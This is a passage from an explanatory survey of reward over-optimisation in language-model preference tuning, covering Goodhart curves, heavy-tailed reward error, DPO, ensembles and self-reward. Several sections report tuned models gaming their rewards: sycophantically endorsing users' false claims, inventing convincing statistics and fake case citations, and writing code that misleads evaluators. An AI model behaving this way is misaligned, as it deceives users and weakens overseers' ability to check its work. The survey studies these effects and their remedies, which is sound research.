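In both formulas, the *a* term raises the score and the *b* term eventually lowers it. Setting the slopes to zero gives a peak at *d* = *a*/2*b* for best-of-N and at *d* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N loses all its gain at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If, hypothetically, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-N gold score peaks at about *N* = 1,400. It has lost only 7% of its gain by *N* = 60,000 and returns to its starting level at about *N* = 200 billion.

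Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from tuning than a smaller one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

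Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same score, and its gold score peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. OpenAI reports that, in settings such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The main limitation is that the gold score also comes from a model, which can score a wrong answer above a right one. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the system with *N* = 10 correctly answered "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. At *N* = 100, it returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At *N* = 30,000, it answered that a pothole is "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity".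 The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

Results on single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The curves show how far a proxy reward model departs from a larger reward model. They don't measure errors that people make when judging answers, or errors that the two reward models share.

### Random error and heavy tails

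Random mistakes in a reward model waste some of the optimisation, but they do not necessarily make it harmful. Suppose the proxy score is an answer's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If an answer's proxy score is *s* above average, its value is on average

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

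above average. When value and error have equal spreads, half of any apparent gain is real. For instance, the best of 100 answers by proxy score appears to be 3.5 standard deviations of value above average but is really only 1.8 above. A perfect judge would have found an answer 2.5 above.

This is regressional Goodhart, and under these assumptions more optimisation always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall in their curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

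The shape of the error's distribution also matters. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and an answer's proxy score is 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given proxy score is correct. In the middle column, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, its density falls off more slowly, in proportion to 1/*x*³ for an error of size *x*.

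| Proxy score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 46% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 33% |

A normal error of 5 is 90 times less likely than one of 4, so a score of 5 probably belongs to a correct answer. With the heavy-tailed error, 20 is almost as likely as 19, so a score of 20 is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, and selecting the highest-scoring answers loses nearly all of the gain.

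Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty need not prevent a model from gaining reward without producing better outputs. Error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, in their definition, if the chance that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, if that chance is 1/*t*², errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million outputs. A tuned model that produces them once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats, even though the other 999 outputs are no better. If the error is normally distributed, raising its average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

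In the theorem, "catastrophic" means only that the average value can end up no higher than the original model's. The proof shows that policies with this result exist, but training might never find them. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average value without limit.

They then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except that the larger model's results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A chatbot that output the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search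 covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and future reward models may differ.

Light tails give less protection when the error depends on the answer's value. Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores outstanding and terrible answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within 1 point of average. A proxy score of 6 then almost certainly belongs to an ordinary answer that the model overrated, because outstanding answers are much rarer. Selecting for higher scores can never raise the average value of the selected answers much above 1. If the reward model made the same errors on every answer, that average would keep rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent of value.

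### Other shapes of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper offers a proof that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true reward changes direction at most once.

As stated, the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose outputs that score higher on the proxy than a share *u* of the others have an average quality of *u* − *u*¹⁰ + *u*¹⁰⁰. Best-of-N then raises quality from 0.42 at *N* = 1 to 0.55 at *N* = 4, lowers it to 0.45 at *N* = 30, and raises it to 0.92 at *N* = 1,000. The first peak a developer finds may therefore not be the highest. The claim is safer if quality, as a function of the proxy score, has at most one turning point.

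An inaccurate proxy may also do no damage. In one of Wahi's examples, a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-N works just as well as with the true reward. In another example, a revised prompt adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The target, the system's precision in identifying defects, did not change.

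*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the pattern affects correctness. It applies best-of-N with a reward model to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and accuracy rises and then falls as *N* grows. The true and pleasing answers from the earlier example show how this can happen. A single draw gives the true answer 50% of the time, and the best of three does so 66.5% of the time. But a pleasing false answer wins whenever one is among the candidates, so accuracy drops to 35% at *N* = 10 and below 1% at *N* = 50.

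### Preference tuning without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearrange the formula for the optimum to get the reward, *r* = β log(π/π₀) + β log *Z*. *Z* is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when they subtract one answer's reward from another's, and the difference depends only on the two models' probabilities. Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

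Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the largest models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

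The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the results do not clearly favour either. GPT-4 is another proxy for human judgement, and a better summary is not always more accurate.

The formula for the optimum also implies a trade-off between reward and the probability an answer had before tuning. Taking its logarithm gives

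$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

If two answers to the same prompt are equally probable after tuning, the one with the higher reward must have been less probable before tuning. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, show that a similar trade-off holds for the averages of large samples. A large sample of answers from the tuned model has a nearly constant average log-probability under that model, so a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the original model. They observed this trade-off in openly available tuned models and found that nucleus sampling and similar methods can change the balance between reward and original probability.

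"Quality" in the paper's title means the reward model's score. The trade-off alone therefore cannot show whether a sample with high reward and low probability contains better answers to which the original model assigned too little probability, or errors that the reward model scores highly but to which the original model correctly assigned low probability.

### How much optimisation the data can support

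A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which a share *p* is relevant to a given prompt. At best, a system can pick the best of those. Combined with a limit of *K* nats on the KL divergence, this gives

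$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Increasing the KL divergence beyond about log(*pM*) brings no further benefit. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by about 2.3 nats, which allows roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-N. The gain grows very slowly. If it is proportional to the square root of log *M*, raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40%.

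To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log *M* explained 99.0%, too close to choose between them, while the square root of *M* explained only 80.3%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the predicted form.

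The theory is less realistic than its fit suggests. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the answers it includes, whereas a real reward model generalises to other answers. The bound also explains why the gain levels off, but not why the gold score falls. The gold score again comes from a model, so the experiment measures how well small reward models learn the preferences of a large one.

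### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. Finding the peak requires some measure of the target, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. Training statistics are a poor substitute. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately it predicted which answer people preferred.

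A KL penalty is a less direct way to stop early. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty only made the model settle sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A penalty also gives little protection against an error that is already fairly likely. In the earlier example, the pleasing false answer becomes the most probable at β = 0.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats, the same as for best-of-5. Wahi notes more generally that a small change can concentrate probability on a flaw close to where the model started.

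Softened best-of-N draws *N* candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to *e*<sup>λ*r*</sup>, where *r* is the candidate's reward. Setting λ = 0 ignores the reward, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. In the same example with *N* = 50, a well-chosen λ keeps accuracy at about 55%, compared with less than 1% for ordinary best-of-N. But ordinary best-of-3 does better than either, at 66.5%. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning λ or *N* to the peak clearly beats standard best-of-N. Their tuning method needs true rewards for a set of outputs, so it too depends on some measure of the target.

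They also propose setting *N* to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, so that there is always at least one candidate. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The method therefore optimises the proxy efficiently, but it does not correct the proxy's errors.

Another approach is pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that lowers the estimated reward of options with little evidence behind them. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts it to best-of-N, and on GSM8K its version kept improving as *N* grew. Pessimism should help most when performance falls because of unusual outputs that the reward model has not learned to judge.

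Developers can also collect new judgements on the tuned model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicted that *k* rounds would add *bd* log *k* to the final gold score if the fitted constants stayed the same from round to round, but they had not tested this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model and its evaluator may instead end up with the same blind spots.

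A reward ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or a more cautious combination, such as the lowest score. If each model's error is independent and has the same spread as the answers' true value, 80% of the apparent gain is real when four models are averaged, compared with 50% for one model. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make some of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figure for four models is only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others that Aouad and colleagues cite.

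Correlated errors are hardest to remove when they come from the raters. If most raters prefer a pleasing false answer to an accurate one, every reward model in an ensemble will learn to score the false answer higher, and more comparisons will only reduce the ensemble's uncertainty about that ranking. Checking the reward models against known answers could still reveal the error if the test includes questions on which raters tend to prefer the false answer.

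## What preference ratings reward besides truth

Raters may like an answer because it agrees with the user, is persuasive, sounds confident, reads like familiar prose or seems expert-written. Correct answers often have these traits, so a rater who has no time to check can reasonably treat them as evidence of accuracy. But tuning a model on these ratings can strengthen the traits without making more of its answers correct.

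### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

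To find out whether ratings reward this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then predicted the raters' choices with

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted checklist in place of a learned reward. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer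 more likely to win.

Truth and agreement conflict only when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that convincingly agreed. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar reward model.

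Agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all agreement as a fault will overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They used three sets of human comparisons, including Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people who try out models online, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

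| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is less true of Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For such invalid claims, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

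Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria, and those criteria can also reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

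They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on criteria for 20 values they had selected as likely to favour sycophancy. The models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts when the criteria promoted the value and on 36.9% when the criteria promoted its opposite. This difference is small given that the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Besides ratings, the prompt can increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, adding a short user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with no further training.

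The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), OpenAI publicly attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. This is plausible because flattery can earn approval immediately, while the harm from acting on bad advice comes later. However, it is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own training, not the result of a controlled experiment.

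### When tuning amplifies agreement

Even if raters sometimes reward agreement, tuning does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition from the formula for the best possible tuned model. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees with it with probability *p*. With β as the penalty per nat of KL divergence, tuning changes that probability by

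$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where *m* is the average of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> over the original model's agreeing or correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all its answers. If the model is nearly certain to correct the user, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and moderate tuning changes little. Otherwise, agreement rises when *m*<sub>agree</sub> is the larger average.

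When optimisation pressure is weak, the comparison depends on the average reward of each group, but when it is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result. Suppose the original model agrees with the false claim 30% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0, and the rest are charming enough to have a reward of 3.

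| β | (no tuning) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that agree | 30% | 26% | 31% | 71% |

The corrections have a higher average reward than the sycophantic answers, so light tuning makes the model less sycophantic. Stronger tuning shifts probability to the charming sycophantic ones, and sycophancy rises well above its starting level.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when ratings give agreement a higher average reward than correction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, this happens exactly when the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, are above zero. Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still get the lower average reward. If raters choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, and the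 reward favours correction.

One study tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. Publicly available reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* sampling chose agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

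Preference tuning should therefore reduce sycophancy on most of these prompts. But overall, a model agreed with users' errors more often after reinforcement learning than before it. One possible reason is that the original model already corrected users on many of the prompts where the reward favours correction, which left little room for improvement.

Sharma and colleagues found that the effect of optimisation on sycophancy also depends on the method. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often repeated the user's mistake when the user credited it to another poet. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model made this less common, but it became more common during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The two experiments started from different models, which may explain part of the difference. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement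 learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

A direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest penalty that prevents any increase in agreement is β log(*m*<sub>agree</sub>/*m*<sub>correct</sub>). In the example at β = 0.5, subtracting 0.86 from the reward for every agreeing answer brings agreement back to 30%. But the developer needs a way to detect both false claims and agreement, and users often imply their views without stating them. The detector is another proxy, and tuning can exploit its errors.

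### Persuasive wrong answers

A rater can be misled even when the user has expressed no opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether tuning makes wrong answers harder to spot. In their reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Each task had 250 questions with known answers.

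Wen and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B for the reading task with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

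Tuning barely changed how often the models were correct but considerably changed the evaluators' judgements. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
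| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after tuning and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

The tuned reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its arguments also supported its choice more consistently, whereas the original model's arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

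However, these findings may not reflect ordinary tuning. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that much of the result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the three set-ups, they found no evidence for the original claims. This objection is serious because a model that cannot learn to answer correctly can only gain reward by becoming more convincing.

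The programming result is also partly due to the choice of reward, which gives full marks to a program that passes only the two easiest tests. The study therefore shows that people can be misled in this way, but it is poor evidence of how often normal preference tuning misleads them. In a forum version of the critique, its authors say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

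### Assured wording and calibration

Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the easily learned features that raters approve of and that tuning then exploits.

Even a mild preference for confidence can greatly reduce how often a model's answers express uncertainty. Suppose a model always guesses the same date, and half of its answers warn that the guess may be wrong. If raters prefer the version without the warning 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward for leaving it out is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.25, tuning makes that version about five times as probable as the one with the warning. The warning then appears in only 17% of the answers, although the guess is no more likely to be right.

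Tuning can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after tuning on multiple-choice exam questions. Before tuning, the probability it gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, but the match was much worse afterward.

The formula for the tuned model shows how this can happen without any change in the model's knowledge. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%. If the reward model scores A one point higher, tuning at β = 0.25 raises A to 98.8%. A is still the best guess and still right 60% of the time. As Wagner and Abend argue, such a probability no longer measures how confident the model should be. Poor calibration of this kind does not by itself show that the model's wording has become more confident.

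Further training does not always push a model's probabilities in this direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example texts instead of comparisons. Outputs can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can reduce either problem. Because this calibrates the model to a set of texts rather than to the truth, it does not show how preference tuning affects factual confidence. Preference comparisons train a model to report its true chance of being right only if the raters reward accurate expressions of doubt, whereas proper scoring rules reward accurate reports directly.

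### Familiar text

Tuned models often give similar answers each time they receive the same request. Jiayi Zhang and others (2025), who developed a prompting method called verbalized sampling, offer one explanation. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would learn this bias, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

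A simple way to express the bias is to add the original model's log-probability to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Here α measures how much raters value familiarity. (It is not the exponent of the power distribution.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

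Among answers of equal quality, tuning therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above 1, which sharpens the distribution. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the power is 3. If one of two equally good jokes was twice as probable as the other before tuning, it becomes eight times as probable afterward. The bias can greatly reduce variety even when raters see no difference in quality.

This need not reduce factual accuracy. In the village church example, the three dates have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If each date has only one wording, raising these probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 52%, 35% and 13%. The expected accuracy of sampling rises from 34.5% to 36.3%, and greedy decoding still gives the same date. Accuracy falls when the familiar answer is wrong, as with the green bananas.

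The model also becomes overconfident, since it now assigns 52% probability to a date that is right 40% of the time. For single-token answers, dividing the logits by 3 would undo this exactly. Familiarity bias is therefore one possible cause of the poor calibration seen after tuning, though the GPT-4 comparison does not identify the cause.

Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining the model. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for a list makes the model produce alternatives to its most probable joke, which it would return if asked for only one.

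Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with an ordinary request to list many answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 77.6% with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the ordinary request. Llama 8B's coverage was 89.3% and 92.4%, respectively. The comparison did not include repeated requests for one answer, the situation verbalized sampling was designed to improve.

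### Citations and legal jargon

Case citations, technical terms and long explanations make a legal answer look expert. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested a reward based only on these features. Instead of human raters, a program counted the citations, legal terms and words in each answer, compared the counts with those of the untuned model, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

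They used this reward to train Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". They then tested it on 320 new questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
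| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while the reward kept rising. The model had stopped giving answers, rather than answering most of the questions wrongly. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward increased with length even beyond that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so in many cases the limit may have cut off the final answer line. Sahoo and Shenk could not distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer, but a test with a higher limit would help.

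The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model's legal reasoning survived. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the tuned model answered five and got one right. The experiment also used only one model and one random seed.

On the smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of the 476 training steps. The KL divergence rose to only 0.007 nats over that period, so the KL penalty did little to prevent the fall.

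It was also hard to tell from a citation's form whether the case was real, and only a search of a case database could show which cases exist. A program found 12 case names in the tuned model's responses to the smaller test set, and all of them passed a test of whether they looked real. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Another, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times.

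A reward for correct answers would help, but it would have to be large. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that the bare response "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the long responses late in training average about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 points to score as high. They also suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length.

A reward model trained on human judgements would differ from this one, because people also reward correct answers and would probably object to a legal opinion with no conclusion. The experiment shows what can happen when a model is rewarded only for the outward signs of expertise, but it doesn't measure how much weight human raters give those signs.

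### Whether raters can check the claim

Preference tuning can also make models more truthful. Truthfulness was one of the features that made answers more likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave higher scores to correction on most prompts. When Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and then used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among its answers, the chosen answers were more truthful than the model's usual ones.

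Whether tuning helps or harms depends largely on whether raters can tell that a claim is false. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a pleasing false one. With probability *c*, the rater detects the error and chooses the true answer. Otherwise, the rater chooses the false one 80% of the time. Overall, the rater chooses the false answer with probability 0.8(1 − *c*), which is above one half when *c* is below 37.5%.

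Tuning magnifies the raters' preference, whether it favors the true answer or the false one. If raters catch half of the errors, they prefer the true answer in 60% of comparisons, and tuning at β = 0.25 multiplies its odds against the false answer by 5. If they catch only a fifth of the errors, they prefer the false answer in 64% of comparisons, and the same tuning multiplies its odds against the true answer by 10.

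The study of 266 misconceptions supports this account. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers answers that agreed with a misconception and answers that corrected it with an explanation. The workers, who could not look anything up, tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model had the same weakness. When the Claude 2 reward model chose among 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, only about 25% were, so truthful answers were often available but the reward model did not choose them.

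Ratings depend on what raters are trying to do as well as on their ability to check. Chatbot Arena voters preferred responses that agreed with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred responses that disagreed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who vote for the response they personally like may judge differently from people in a study about values.

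Shapira and colleagues make the related conjecture that ratings favour sycophancy more when raters wrote the prompts themselves, because they may hold the misconception in question. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, since its voters write their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

Asking more people to rate each answer has the same limit as self-consistency, because a majority vote only reinforces the answer most of them prefer. When most raters misjudge a claim, each rater needs better ways to check it, such as sources or more time to read them.

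## Training on the model's own confidence, majority votes or factuality scores

People often cannot tell whether an answer is right, so some developers train on rewards that a program computes. The program can measure how confident the model is, how often its answers agree with each other, or how many of its claims an outside source supports. Confidence and agreement can be measured without checking any facts about the world. Training on them often raises accuracy at first, but with continued training, accuracy can fall to almost zero while the reward stays at its maximum.

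### Log-probability as the reward

With a KL penalty of β per nat, the best tuned model multiplies each answer's original probability π₀ by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward. Talwar and colleagues set the reward to β(α − 1) log π₀, using a frozen copy of the original model to compute π₀. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(\alpha-1)\log \pi_0(y \mid x)} = \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha},$$

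which is the power distribution. β cancels, so the reward alone fixes the exponent.

Without the penalty, training maximises the average of log π₀ over the model's outputs. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best policy is to output the mode of π₀ every time. If this training succeeded on a translation model whose mode is the empty string, the model would always output the empty string.

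Many methods score answers with the model that is being trained, not with a frozen copy. This makes the penalty much weaker. If the reward is log π, where π is the current model, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_0] + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi].$$

The first term is largest when the model always outputs the mode of π₀. If β is at most 1, the second term is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the model always gives the same output. Always giving the mode therefore maximises both terms, despite the penalty. With a frozen scorer, the exponent would be 1 + 1/β, so training at β = 0.5 would only have cubed the original probabilities.

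### Why a model can improve without new information

A model that trains on its own outputs learns nothing new about the world. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can still improve, because some of what it has learned is hard to extract by sampling. Finding a model's most probable response can take an impractical amount of computation, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. Sharpening can therefore be done by training instead of decoding, using these probabilities to pick out good responses and making the model more likely to produce them directly.

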